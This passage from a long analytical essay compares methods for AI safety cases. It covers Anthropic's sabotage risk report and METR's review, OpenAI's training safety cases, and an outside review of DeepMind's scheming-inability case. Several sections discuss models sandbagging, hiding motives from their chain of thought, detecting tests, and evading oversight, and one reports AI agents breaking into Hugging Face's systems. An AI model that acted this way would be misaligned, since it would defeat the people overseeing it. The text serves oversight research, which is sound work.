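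Feakins and colleagues reply that this is a straw man. The Ministry of Defence expects engineers to manage safety until they take a system out of service, and in 2008 Kelly was already criticising safety cases that become "shelf-ware". They answer Greenblatt similarly, arguing that a proper safety case brings together evidence about risk from throughout development, which is close to what he wants. They think his criticism does apply to the after-the-fact safety cases they object to in AI, which could easily become paper safety.

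The reply answers Bowen and colleagues on what the ministry expects, but it is less convincing about what organisations do. The Nimrod's safety case came from an experienced manufacturer working under formal rules, and Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases in general tended to go unused. If safety engineers blame every failure on a badly made case, no failure can count against the method. The reply also leaves Greenblatt's point about incentives largely unanswered, since a company under pressure to release a model may know what a good safety case looks like and still not produce one.

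### Risk cases, hazard analysis and fixed rules

The term "risk case" refers to two different remedies. Haddon-Cave's version would replace the safety case. He chose the name to remind authors to manage risk rather than assume safety. He agreed with Kelly and John McDermid, also of York, that authors should argue that "the risks are controlled" and identify where more work is needed. For Clymer and colleagues, a risk case is an argument that the system is dangerous, much like a counter-case, and they suggested that reviewers consider it alongside the developer's safety case.

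Feakins and colleagues object to the second proposal. They argue that the Ministry of Defence has already considered and rejected risk cases, and that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them. The Military Aviation Authority (MAA) does still use the term "safety case", and its manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, presents the Nimrod's lessons as pitfalls for authors to avoid. But Feakins and colleagues don't give the ministry's reasons when they raise this objection. The ministry also seems to have rejected risk cases as Haddon-Cave's replacement for safety cases, so its decision is weak evidence about whether a separate argument for danger would help reviewers of AI.

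People writing an adversarial risk case would be biased towards finding danger and could fill it with weak objections. They would also need nearly as much access to the model and its test results as the developer has. If they had that access, though, a decision-maker could at least tell what to examine by comparing the two opposing arguments, which may not be possible with only an argument for safety.

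Leveson's own method is systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA). Engineers using it start with the losses they want to prevent and don't begin from a claim that the system is safe. They draw the system as a set of controllers, including people and organisations, that give commands and receive feedback. Then they ask how each command could lead to harm, and finally what could cause that to happen. One command in the medical assistant is the filter's instruction to block questions about children. STPA has four standard ways for a command to go wrong:

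| Way of going wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give a command that is needed | The filter lets through a question about a four-year-old's dose |
| The controller gives a command that causes harm | The filter blocks a parent whose child has just swallowed a bottle of tablets |
| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The filter acts after the dose has appeared on the screen |
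| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The filter checks the first message in a conversation but not later ones |

The company had earlier relied on the filter in the second row to answer a doubt about children's doses. A team defending the claim that the assistant doesn't recommend unsafe doses might never notice that the filter can also cause harm. When the filter blocks a question, the assistant recommends no dose, so the block can't count against that claim.

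STPA doesn't tell engineers how often these failures will happen. It is also harder to use where nobody understands why a controller gives a particular command, as with a neural network. Someone still has to decide whether the remaining danger is acceptable and explain why, so STPA could replace the search for supporting evidence but probably not the whole safety case. A good analysis also doesn't help if people ignore it, as happened after the engineers working on the Nimrod listed H73.

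Fixed rules avoid some of these problems because they leave less to argue about. If the ministry had required fire suppression wherever fuel could reach a hot duct, an inspector could have checked the Nimrod without reading any reports. The bay where the fire started had no fire suppression. But regulators can write such rules only for dangers they already understand, and there are few equivalents for frontier AI. Rules about the review itself would be easier to write. A regulator could forbid release while any potentially catastrophic hazard is unclassified, or refuse to accept a signature from someone who hasn't read the case. These rules would have caught two of the faults in the Nimrod review. They would do less about a hazard that someone had read about and wrongly called tolerable, because catching that error requires judging the substance of the case.

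### Asking decision-makers to show their understanding

In August 2026, Barrett and colleagues proposed a remedy aimed at the people who approve a system. They argue that a good safety case used to be evidence that whoever wrote it understood the system, because they couldn't have written it otherwise. In their view, it is becoming weaker evidence as companies work faster and use AI to produce documents that look coherent even if nobody understands them. They therefore want organisations to set out the understanding behind a decision and let others test it.

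They divide what a decision-maker needs to understand into four parts: the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision and its consequences, and the reason for choosing this decision over the alternatives. The first three are not enough without the last. An executive might know everything about whether to release a model to the public and still fail to consider a limited trial that would have been better.

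The first of their two documents is the *Understanding Basis*, which experts build from an Assurance 2.0 safety case. Assurance 2.0 already deals with defeaters and with the weight of the evidence, which Barrett and colleagues discuss as "tethering". The experts then look for "felicitous falsehoods", the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term for simplifications that are untrue but helpful, and ask whether each is true enough for this decision. They also compare the safety case with knowledge from other fields and try to explain any surprises.

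They also look for "pathological coherence", where an argument is consistent only because it leaves out awkward facts. One suggested question is whether the case becomes consistent only when its authors narrow the system's boundary. Someone who asked that about the medical assistant might discover that the company had excluded the pharmacists who deal with the assistant's mistakes.

The decision-maker writes the second document, the *Personal Understanding Statement*, a small safety case whose top-level claim is that they understand enough to make the decision. For each of the four parts, they have to show that they can reason about it, explain it, predict the effects of a change, challenge it and say how it might need revising. They may rely on other people's expertise, which Barrett and colleagues call "warranted deference", but they have to say where they do so and why the trust is justified.

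They also list what they don't understand. For the medical director who has to approve the assistant, the list might include:

| Item | How well she understands it | Does the decision depend on it? | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the filter's software works | Its role only | No, only on its measured error rate | Records the gap and continues |
| Why the test questions resemble patients' questions | Partly | Yes | Finds out, gives a reason to trust someone who knows, or withholds approval |

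Some of the proposed tests are meant to be uncomfortable. The decision-maker might have to defend the safety case without help from AI, or find the flaw in a convincing argument that an AI system wrote. Barrett and colleagues suspect the ability to make predictions will be especially important. Vague unease is also a reason to investigate, and becomes a defeater if the investigation doesn't resolve it.

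A team of four tried the method over 12 weeks, with support from a research leader and the method's developer. In their main scenario, a fictional company called RobotCorp, whose robots share a workspace with people, wants to use an AI agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write software. Team members played the experts and the decision-maker. They hoped to reuse a published Google DeepMind safety case, but it covered only Google's internal use of its models. It also addressed only severe harm, which the team took to mean more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million.

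The team could not justify the original plan. It limited the agent to product developers, added controls, and changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more controls and evidence. When the team compared its argument with official guidance on insider threats, it found that it had not considered an AI that manipulates employees or helps an outsider access company data.

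In the second scenario, a stress test, the team sketched how the method would apply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book about superintelligent AI. Because no such system exists to measure, the argument had to cover a general category of systems and rely more on theory and indirect evidence. The team found it could still apply the Understanding Basis and identify the less justified parts of the argument.

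Barrett and colleagues report as their main finding that the method was "generative", because the analyses led the team to change the system, the argument and the decision. The team set out to approve a deployment and ended up not approving it, which is encouraging. But the people who developed the method also judged the trial, and nobody reviewed the same scenario with an ordinary safety case for comparison. The team also lacked the evidence to complete the tethering analysis and did not assess residual risk.

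More importantly, the team wrote tests of understanding but never gave them to anyone. Writing the statements did make team members admit to gaps in their knowledge of a case they had worked on themselves, but there is no evidence yet that the tests can distinguish an executive who understands a safety case from one who has memorised a briefing. This matters because staff or an AI system could write the rest of an executive's Personal Understanding Statement, which would then be more paper safety.

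Even a simple version of the test might have helped with the Nimrod. Anyone who had to explain in person what BAE Systems had done about H73 would have needed to open the reports. A large AI company would be harder to examine because of its chains of deference. Barrett and colleagues describe a chief executive who relies on a technology chief, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. Their method would require a written reason for trust at each step, but they leave open what counts as a good enough reason.

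## The case for risk reports in prose with outside review

A company can rely less on chains of deference if outsiders read the whole argument. Some frontier AI developers have started to arrange this. They write the argument in ordinary prose rather than diagrams, show it to a small group of outside experts along with some confidential material, and let the experts publish an opinion.

The best-documented example is *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues considered whether the company's models might act against its intentions in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. They concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. They wrote the report as practice for obligations that Anthropic might later have under its safety framework. Anthropic released it with two reviews, one from an internal team and the other METR's *Review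 of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR is a research organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own.

Anthropic's risk report has a similar name to the reports Greenblatt proposed, but he wanted developers to publish evidence of danger, whereas Anthropic argues for a conclusion. The report has an objective, arguments, evidence and a scope, so it is close to a safety case as Buhl and colleagues define one.

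### Why developers might prefer prose

Anthropic's argument covers nine ways in which Claude Opus 4 could do serious harm, such as holding back on safety research, tampering with the training data of later models, or distorting decisions inside a government. For each one, the authors list the factors that reduce the risk and estimate how strong they are. They also make three general claims that count against all nine:

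1. Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that take more than tens of minutes without help.
2. On complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one conversation to the next.

In a diagram, connecting each of three claims to each of nine pathways takes 27 arrows. In prose, a writer can state each claim once and then discuss the pathways where it matters most. The writer can also say "very low but not fully negligible", a qualification that GSN has no symbol for.

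Some judgements don't belong under any single claim. METR worried less about several of its own objections because of its experience with earlier models. That experience slightly supports many parts of the argument without settling any of them, so it would be hard to place in a tree of claims. A biologist or a board member can also read prose without learning a notation. Prose may be quicker to revise than a structured argument, though nobody seems to have timed both methods on the same system.

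### What METR saw and what it disputed

The review began on 20 August 2025 and took about ten weeks. METR received the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds. It also sent Anthropic a checklist of ten assumptions it expected its assessment to depend on, and asked the company to confirm or deny each. One assumption was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant ability.

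The reviewers asked to check the answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. They completed only one interview before publishing, and it revealed no substantial inconsistency. They also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation it had used to train Opus 4 than earlier models. A developer that wanted to mislead the reviewers probably could have.

METR broke the prose into sixteen claims and rated each one. It agreed with fourteen, including the conclusion that the risk was very low, and "mostly" agreed with the other two, general claims 2 and 3. It found three issues that it called significant, but no critical issues, meaning ones likely to change the conclusion.

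Two of these arise because claim 2 is limited to complex tasks. Anthropic also relied on it to argue that Opus 4 could not be concealing a deceptive motive, but the reviewers thought a model might just not mention such a motive in its *chain of thought*, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Leaving out the motive may not be a complex task, so claim 2 wouldn't rule it out. Noticing that a situation is a test may not be complex either. If Opus 4 could do that without writing anything down, its good behaviour in Anthropic's tests would be weaker evidence for claim 3.

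For the third, METR objected that Anthropic had not explained how it decided which harmful actions were too complex for the model. Which actions are too complex depends partly on the company's own precautions. Without them, current systems could conceivably carry out some kinds of sabotage.

Several minor objections concerned evidence that didn't bear on its claim. For example, Anthropic cited how easily users could trick Opus 4 as a sign of its limited ability. But a highly capable model could be just as easy to trick, so this evidence would score close to zero on Bloomfield and Rushby's measure. Anthropic also cited trials in which auditors found flaws that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. The flaws were broad and easy to trigger, so the auditors' success was little evidence that they would catch a subtle one.

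### What changed

An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor issues and 6 significant ones, and the final version lists 9 minor and 3 significant. Some of the issues in the final version were new, so the drop understates how many of the earlier issues Anthropic had dealt with.

The checklist led to the most important correction. Anthropic first answered that its training had put a negligible amount of pressure on the chain of thought. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to keep certain reasoning out of the text that monitors read. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the amount may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A reader with only the original report could not have discovered the error, whether the argument was presented in prose or in a diagram, because the report was consistent but relied on an incorrect factual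 claim.

The reviewers also gave the public some assurance about material it couldn't see. They confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred, and they judged the redactions reasonable. At their suggestion, Anthropic disclosed that it had given them the estimate of extra computation, but it didn't publish the figure. Outsiders know which ten checklist questions the reviewers asked but must trust the reviewers about the answers, which remain private.

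### One passage restated

In support of claim 1, Anthropic wrote that it had made great efforts to train Opus 4 to perform better and more reliably. It continued: "Sandbagging in the face of such training would likely be very difficult." Restated as claim, warrant and evidence, the passage might look like this:

```
CLAIM      Opus 4's errors on long, complex tasks reflect its real
           ability. It is not sandbagging.

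WARRANT    Training for reliability makes it very difficult to
           sandbag on long, complex tasks.

EVIDENCE   Anthropic trained Opus 4 intensively for reliability.
           (Record: none cited.)
```

The original wording leaves out the length of the training tasks. Including it in the warrant makes it easy to see the gap METR found. If the training concentrated on short tasks, it may have done little to prevent sandbagging on long ones. The evidence line is also incomplete, because Anthropic says the training took place but doesn't cite a record of it. METR's reviewers noticed both problems by reading the prose, so experts don't need the restatement, but it would help a reader who knows less about training.

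The restatement also has no place for the word "likely", and it omits a second argument from the same discussion, that a model would have little reason to sandbag because Anthropic uses an unreliable model less and gives it fewer opportunities to do harm. (The reviewers weren't convinced, since a model might benefit from being underestimated.) In prose, a reader can see that one argument is about means and the other is about motive, and that either would be enough if correct. Someone who saw them as two boxes under one claim might assume that the claim needed both. METR rated both of its objections as minor, but the three lines don't show how much depends on them.

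### Reviews of later reports

Anthropic's next sabotage report concerned Claude Opus 4.6. In March, METR (2026) published two reviews of it, one of the version dated 11 February and one of a revised version it received on 3 March. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revised version in content, and promised a further review if any other changes affected its opinion. For the second review, METR read five passages unavailable to the public and a draft internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. Each review has an appendix listing the differences between the two.

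Anthropic then published a broader risk report, with a section on the danger from models that automate research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) questioned the section's survey evidence, because METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys. METR also thought the overall argument overlooked that AI could speed up AI research substantially before it could do all of it. This is a completeness problem like those in the cyber template, because showing that a model can't replace researchers doesn't show that it is safe to let it make them much faster.

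The report and the review covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models. By the time the review came out in May, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. Even with the report written in prose, the process was too slow to keep up with new models.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI has adopted the term "safety case" for *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the process reinforces whatever scores well. Anthropic's reports mostly treat this stage as background. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out guidelines for reinforcement learning. OpenAI now thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning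 run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

The guidelines have three technical pillars, which The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists as alignment training, containment and monitoring:

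| Pillar | What the developer has to argue | Examples of what it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | The training is unlikely to reward bad behaviour | Check the tasks and the automatic graders; track whether the model recognises tests |
| Containment | The model can't get out of its isolated environment | Test the environment repeatedly; keep records that nobody can alter |
| Monitoring | Someone will notice harmful actions in time | Watch the run live; pause it if nobody responds to a priority alert |

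*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜 (Bu Shuqing) for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, gives the most detailed account of the review procedure. When the safety case is complete, another member of staff writes a dissent report, looking for holes in the argument and separately estimating the risk. The training team has to reply. Then the head of research or a research vice-president, the head of safety, and the chief scientist review the case, and each of them can veto the run. Managers responsible for a run also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. OpenAI should be ready to pause every run that depends on a safety case if a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate that case.

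This partly answers the objection from Feakins and colleagues that AI developers write safety cases only to justify finished models. The dissent report is also a modest version of the counter-case. But its author and everyone with a veto work for the same company, and they lack the independence of a nuclear or offshore regulator that can refuse permission. Three vetoes offer much more protection than one only if their holders have different information or incentives, and all three may be under pressure from the same release date.

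In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that he would also like the board and ordinary technical staff to have vetoes, so that one level of management doesn't hold all the veto power. He thinks the guidelines are a good list, but that even full compliance with them wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

The evidence is mixed on whether OpenAI's managers would stop a run. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two employees warned executives about security months before the July incident and were told that testing had to move as fast as possible to meet the release schedule. OpenAI replied that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems. Since then, the company has paused training of its most capable models and held back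 a finished one, GPT-6.1 Astra. These decisions count somewhat against Greenblatt's prediction that companies would go ahead regardless, although OpenAI made them after a public scandal.

A dissent procedure also depends on staff feeling able to dissent. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told OpenAI's oversight bodies in a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the company had just dismissed all three of them and that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Wang had co-led the safety cases programme. Accounts of the dismissals differ, and the letter gives only one side.

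### OpenAI's practice in November 2026

By November, OpenAI described safety cases as a process it had already introduced. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. This is broader than the September guidelines, which covered only reinforcement learning. Decisions "may be reviewed" with an internal Safety Advisory Group, under the oversight of a board committee. This wording does not specify how many decisions the group sees.

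*OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, an article on the Russian news site The Insider, reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now have an approved safety case. A company that runs many such jobs would need many safety cases. Some are probably short, and they may have little in common with the documents that a nuclear operator revises for decades.

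OpenAI does not appear to have published a full safety case for any training run. Outsiders know what these documents should contain, but they can't judge the quality of a finished one. Anthropic's pilot report is public except for marked redactions.

Some outsiders are getting access, though. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will carry out two assessments of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, one on alignment and one on monitoring. Depending on the assessment, OpenAI will provide source code, training data, unfinished versions of models, and conversations with researchers.

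Apollo's part of the work is the closest to a review of a safety case. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI examining four claims, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi:

- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers' safeguards.
- Strong tests and red teaming do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
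- If a model did reason about subversion, that reasoning would be detectable.

These four claims are precise enough for a reviewer to dispute one at a time. But without OpenAI's safety case, a reader can't tell what conclusion the company draws from them or what else that conclusion requires. All four could be true even if OpenAI has never tested the model in the setting where customers will use it.

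Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a removal affects what readers can assess. It can't publish what employees say in discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

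OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

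### Prose and diagrams compared

Diagrams are clearly better for tracing which claims depend on a piece of evidence. If a reviewer of a well-drawn case learns that one test was faulty, she can follow the arrows from it to every claim that depends on it. In a long prose report she has to search, and may miss a sentence that relies on the test without naming it. METR complained that Anthropic hadn't made clear which evidence would change the conclusion if it turned out to be wrong. A diagram would only partly answer this complaint, because an arrow shows what supports a claim but not how much. A developer could answer it fully in prose by numbering the claims and stating under each one what would overturn it.

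Staff time is harder to compare. The CERN team counted the working days it spent on its diagram, but METR does not report the staff time for its pilot review, and reviewing an argument is a different job from writing one. Prose can also shift work from the author to the reviewer. METR had to extract sixteen claims before it could rate them, and any later reader who wants to check the argument in detail must either repeat that work or rely on METR's version.

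A reviewer's access to information depends on the agreement with the developer, whatever the form of the argument. The CERN engineers drew their diagram from public documents, and METR read confidential text to review a prose report. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case had little contact with the developer. Access seems to matter more than notation for finding false premises, since Anthropic corrected its statement about training pressure only after someone with permission to ask for details did so.

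A reviewer's independence also depends on the contract. Anthropic checked METR's pilot review before publication under a nondisclosure agreement, but it changed nothing, and METR understood the check to cover only confidential information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers several companies, and the participants had no right to approve its text. METR considers this a meaningful improvement but says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

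## An outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming safety case

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed a safety case from Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. They had little more than published documents, whereas METR could question Anthropic and read confidential material. DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. The reviewers used Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 and concluded that the safety case did not justify a conclusion as strong as the one DeepMind had stated.

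### DeepMind's argument

Mary Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind published the safety case in May 2025, in a paper called *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They argued that even if the model had bad aims, it could not do severe damage from inside the company, for example by sabotaging code or research, or by misleading people who make important decisions. They did not try to show that the model had good aims, which would be much harder.

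The argument depends on two abilities. *Situational awareness* is a model's ability to work out relevant details of its own setting and use them. *Stealth* is its ability to get around oversight without anyone noticing. In logical form, the argument is:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, the model needs both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
2. The model lacks at least one of these abilities.
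3. Therefore the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

The argument is valid, because a model that lacks something necessary for the harm can't cause the harm. DeepMind only had to show that one ability was missing, though it offered evidence about both. The outline below gives its reasons for each premise in shortened wording:

```
The model could not cause severe harm, even if misaligned.
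  |
  +-- Severe harm needs both abilities.
  |     |
  |     +-- It needs top human-level stealth.
  |     |     - Humans under default oversight cannot cause
  |     |       severe harm.
  |     |     - Oversight of the model is at least as strong.
  |     |     - The model has no relevant advantage over humans.
  |     |
  |     +-- It needs basic situational awareness.
  |           - Experts agree on this.
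  |
  +-- The model lacks at least one of them.
        |
        +-- It lacks top human-level stealth.
        |     - The test tasks reflect the stealth that real
        |       scheming requires.
        |     - The model does worse on them than humans.
        |
        +-- It lacks basic situational awareness.
              - A model that fails the test tasks lacks it.
              - The model fails them.
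```

DeepMind wrote five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model answers customer support tickets and can work faster by breaking the rules. A separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them, so the model gets the best score by working out when it can break the rules without being caught. In one situational awareness test, a configuration file limits how much text the model can produce at a time. The task needs a longer answer, so the model has to notice the limit and edit the file.

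Gemini 2.5 Pro solved two of the five stealth challenges and two of the eleven situational awareness challenges, according to Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Google judged that the model had not reached either of the capability levels it had set for this risk. DeepMind warned readers to take its human baselines "with a pinch of salt" and described its thresholds as "somewhat arbitrary". It expected the conclusion to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months.

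### How the reviewers worked

Six people each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, or about four person-months in total. Together they knew about safety engineering, machine learning, AI governance and testing AI models, but some had never worked on a safety case. They began by studying CAE and Assurance 2.0. Then they read DeepMind's paper independently and wrote down their doubts. Finally, they spent six weeks on a structured analysis, dividing the work among themselves.

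The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind. Phuong explained the intended meaning of the top-level claim before the project started, and DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing the argument and its tests, and thought the argument was unusually clear for a public justification for releasing a frontier model. They still followed Leveson's advice and tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy.

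### Scope and system model

The reviewers could not tell what decision the safety case was meant to support. They listed fourteen purposes DeepMind might have had, including justifying a deployment, building a reusable template for later updates of the safety case, and heading off regulation.

The top-level claim was also unclear. In its diagram, DeepMind claimed that "AI model X in deployment Y" would be unable to do severe harm, even if it had bad aims. X and Y are placeholders, although the evidence is about particular models. DeepMind didn't mention scheming in the diagram, so a reader could take the claim to cover accidents and misuse as well. In the abstract, DeepMind wrote that the models were "almost certainly incapable" of the harm, but it left "almost certainly" out of the diagram.

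The reviewers understood that DeepMind had worded the claim broadly on purpose. DeepMind assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. The broad wording makes the premise about oversight much more important, because the tests of stealth and situational awareness can't rule out harm from a model that isn't hiding anything.

DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the safety case. In another paper it had described severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers objected that nobody can review a safety claim without knowing which harms it covers. Drawing on a New York law and a British government scale, they defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

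The deployment setting was unclear too. DeepMind said the safety case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or across Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind did not say which teams would use the model, what tools it would have or who could shut it down.

The reviewers therefore drew their own model of the system, with eleven components, including the language model, its memory, the tools it can use, the software that monitors it and the people who review its work. Their claim that DeepMind had tested only the language model is too strong, since by their own account the situational awareness tests involve an agent that can use a Linux computer and change its configuration files. But the tests did not reproduce the combination of tools, memory and monitoring that Google's staff would use. A model that fails to discover a fact about its setting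 in a short test might receive that fact in its instructions at work, or learn it over many sessions.

### Risk pathways and criticality

Next, the reviewers looked for ways an internally deployed model could cause severe harm. Some were direct, such as a misaligned model acting on its own or an employee accidentally giving a model too much access. Others were gradual, such as a model weakening safety systems that a later model would get around, or staff relying on AI so heavily that they no longer understood what it was doing.

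Several of these pathways require neither stealth nor situational awareness. This is a serious problem for the broad claim in DeepMind's diagram but a smaller one for the narrower claim about scheming. An employee's mistake, for example, doesn't show that a model could scheme successfully without stealth.

The reviewers then assessed the system's criticality using the same three factors as car makers. They rated the severity of the harm high and people's exposure to it substantial, and considered control uncertain because scheming is by definition hard to detect. In aviation or car making, they said, similar ratings would call for the strictest standards, including formal hazard analysis, numerical risk targets and independent assessment. DeepMind had not published a criticality analysis or most of the engineering records that normally accompany a safety case.

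The exposure rating depends on what "internal deployment" means. A trial by twenty researchers without access to Google's products would have much lower exposure than use throughout the company. The reviewers reasonably assumed a demanding setting, since DeepMind had not ruled one out. However, their rating applies to that assumption rather than to a known deployment.

### Notation, logic and defeaters

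The reviewers compared DeepMind's diagram with the rules of CAE and found many departures. The diagram had no side-warrants explaining why each step worked, and it attached evidence directly to claims. For example, it cited DeepMind's tests to support the claim that those tests reflect real-world stealth, without an argument connecting the two.

Two reviewers each took one branch of the argument, looked for defeaters at every step, and then criticised each other's work. They published twenty defeaters, ten of which they labelled as doubts that DeepMind had already raised. For instance, DeepMind had noted that a model might act too fast for human overseers, and that commercial pressure might lead a company to watch AI less closely than it watches people.

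DeepMind called these doubts important but still expected its conclusion to hold in the near future. It did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why that risk was acceptable, so all ten doubts were still open defeaters by the standard of Assurance 2.0.

The reviewers also objected that DeepMind's safety case required only that the model lack at least one of the two abilities. A model with stealth but no situational awareness might get the information it needs from its instructions, and one with situational awareness but no stealth might persuade employees to relax their oversight. The reviewers recommended that DeepMind show that the model lacks both.

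These examples are reasons to doubt premise 1 rather than the argument's logic, because they suggest that severe harm may not require both abilities. If either ability can be enough by itself, DeepMind has to rule out both, so the recommended change follows. DeepMind would then have to defend both sets of tests to the same standard, because a failure of either would defeat the conclusion.

### The premise about human oversight

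The reviewers' most important finding concerns DeepMind's reason for requiring such a high level of stealth. One box in the diagram contains the claim that "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". DeepMind labelled the evidence for it "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found no formal threat modelling, worked examples or case studies in the paper, only a short passage in which DeepMind argued that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company. DeepMind inferred that a model under comparable oversight would need to be as stealthy as those people.

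The reviewers called this an intuitive analogy. It depends on three assumptions: that ordinary oversight has been enough to prevent severe harm by insiders, that companies will watch AI at least as closely as they watch employees, and that AI resembles people in the ways that matter for oversight. DeepMind itself lists reasons to doubt the last two. For example, a reviewer might not understand code written by a model with superhuman programming skill, even if the model didn't try to hide what the code did.

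The reviewers challenged the historical claim by describing two accidents, one at the security company CrowdStrike and one at the trading firm Knight Capital. Elsewhere they mentioned a third case, at the French bank Société Générale.

| Case | What happened | Loss | Severe by the reviewers' definition? | Did someone deliberately evade oversight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | A faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows systems | An estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone | Yes | No |
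| Knight Capital, August 2012 | A faulty software release sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes | Over $460 million | No | No |
| Société Générale, January 2008 | The bank discovered that a trader had concealed huge unauthorised positions | About €4.9 billion | Yes | Yes |

The Knight Capital loss was less than half of the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, though it shows how quickly software can do damage. The CrowdStrike outage meets their definition of severe harm but might not meet DeepMind's description of harm to humanity. DeepMind could therefore reject this counter-example by setting a much higher threshold, but it would then have to admit that its safety case doesn't cover billion-dollar losses.

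Whether an accident is a fair counter-example depends on how one reads the premise. DeepMind's wording is that people under default oversight *cannot* cause severe harm, so a single severe accident refutes it, whatever anyone intended. The accidents also count against the broad top-level claim, which DeepMind apparently meant to apply whether or not a model was scheming.

DeepMind's supporting passage, however, is about sabotage and takeover. A fairer version of the premise might be that people without exceptional stealth can't *deliberately* cause severe harm under default oversight. An accident doesn't refute this, because it shows only that oversight sometimes fails, not that someone could make it fail on purpose. Companies make so many software changes that a few bad ones get past every check, but a saboteur needs one particular change to get through and faces investigation if it looks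 suspicious.

Accidents are still relevant to the narrower premise because a saboteur can make sabotage look like an accident. If a careless engineer's faulty update can pass review, a model's deliberately faulty update might pass too, since the model only has to seem careless. This may take much less stealth than a long deception. A model that writes thousands of changes would also have far more opportunities than one employee. Catching the culprit afterwards is little help if the first successful attempt causes severe harm.

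Société Générale is a better counter-example because the trader intended to get around the bank's controls. The reviewers counted it among cases that involved nothing like top human-level covert behaviour, but they didn't defend that description. DeepMind could reply that someone who hid such large positions from a bank must have been exceptionally good at hiding things. Settling the point would require studying a range of insider cases to see how much skill each one took.

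The burden of proof is on the developer, so DeepMind would still have to support its premise even if it rejected all three examples. The reviewers did not need to prove that ordinary people can cause severe harm under oversight.

### The evidence for situational awareness

DeepMind described the need for basic situational awareness as expert consensus and cited two sources. The first, Ajeya Cotra's 2022 report, describes a model that deceives its overseers by reasoning about its own training. The reviewers thought it supported the idea that deliberate scheming requires some situational awareness, but not any particular minimum level. The second, a 2024 paper by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, also describes failures that don't require situational awareness, such as a model learning the wrong goal. A claim limited to scheming doesn't cover those failures, so this criticism, like the one based on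 accidents, is stronger against the diagram's wording than against the rest of DeepMind's paper.

### How strongly the tests support the claims

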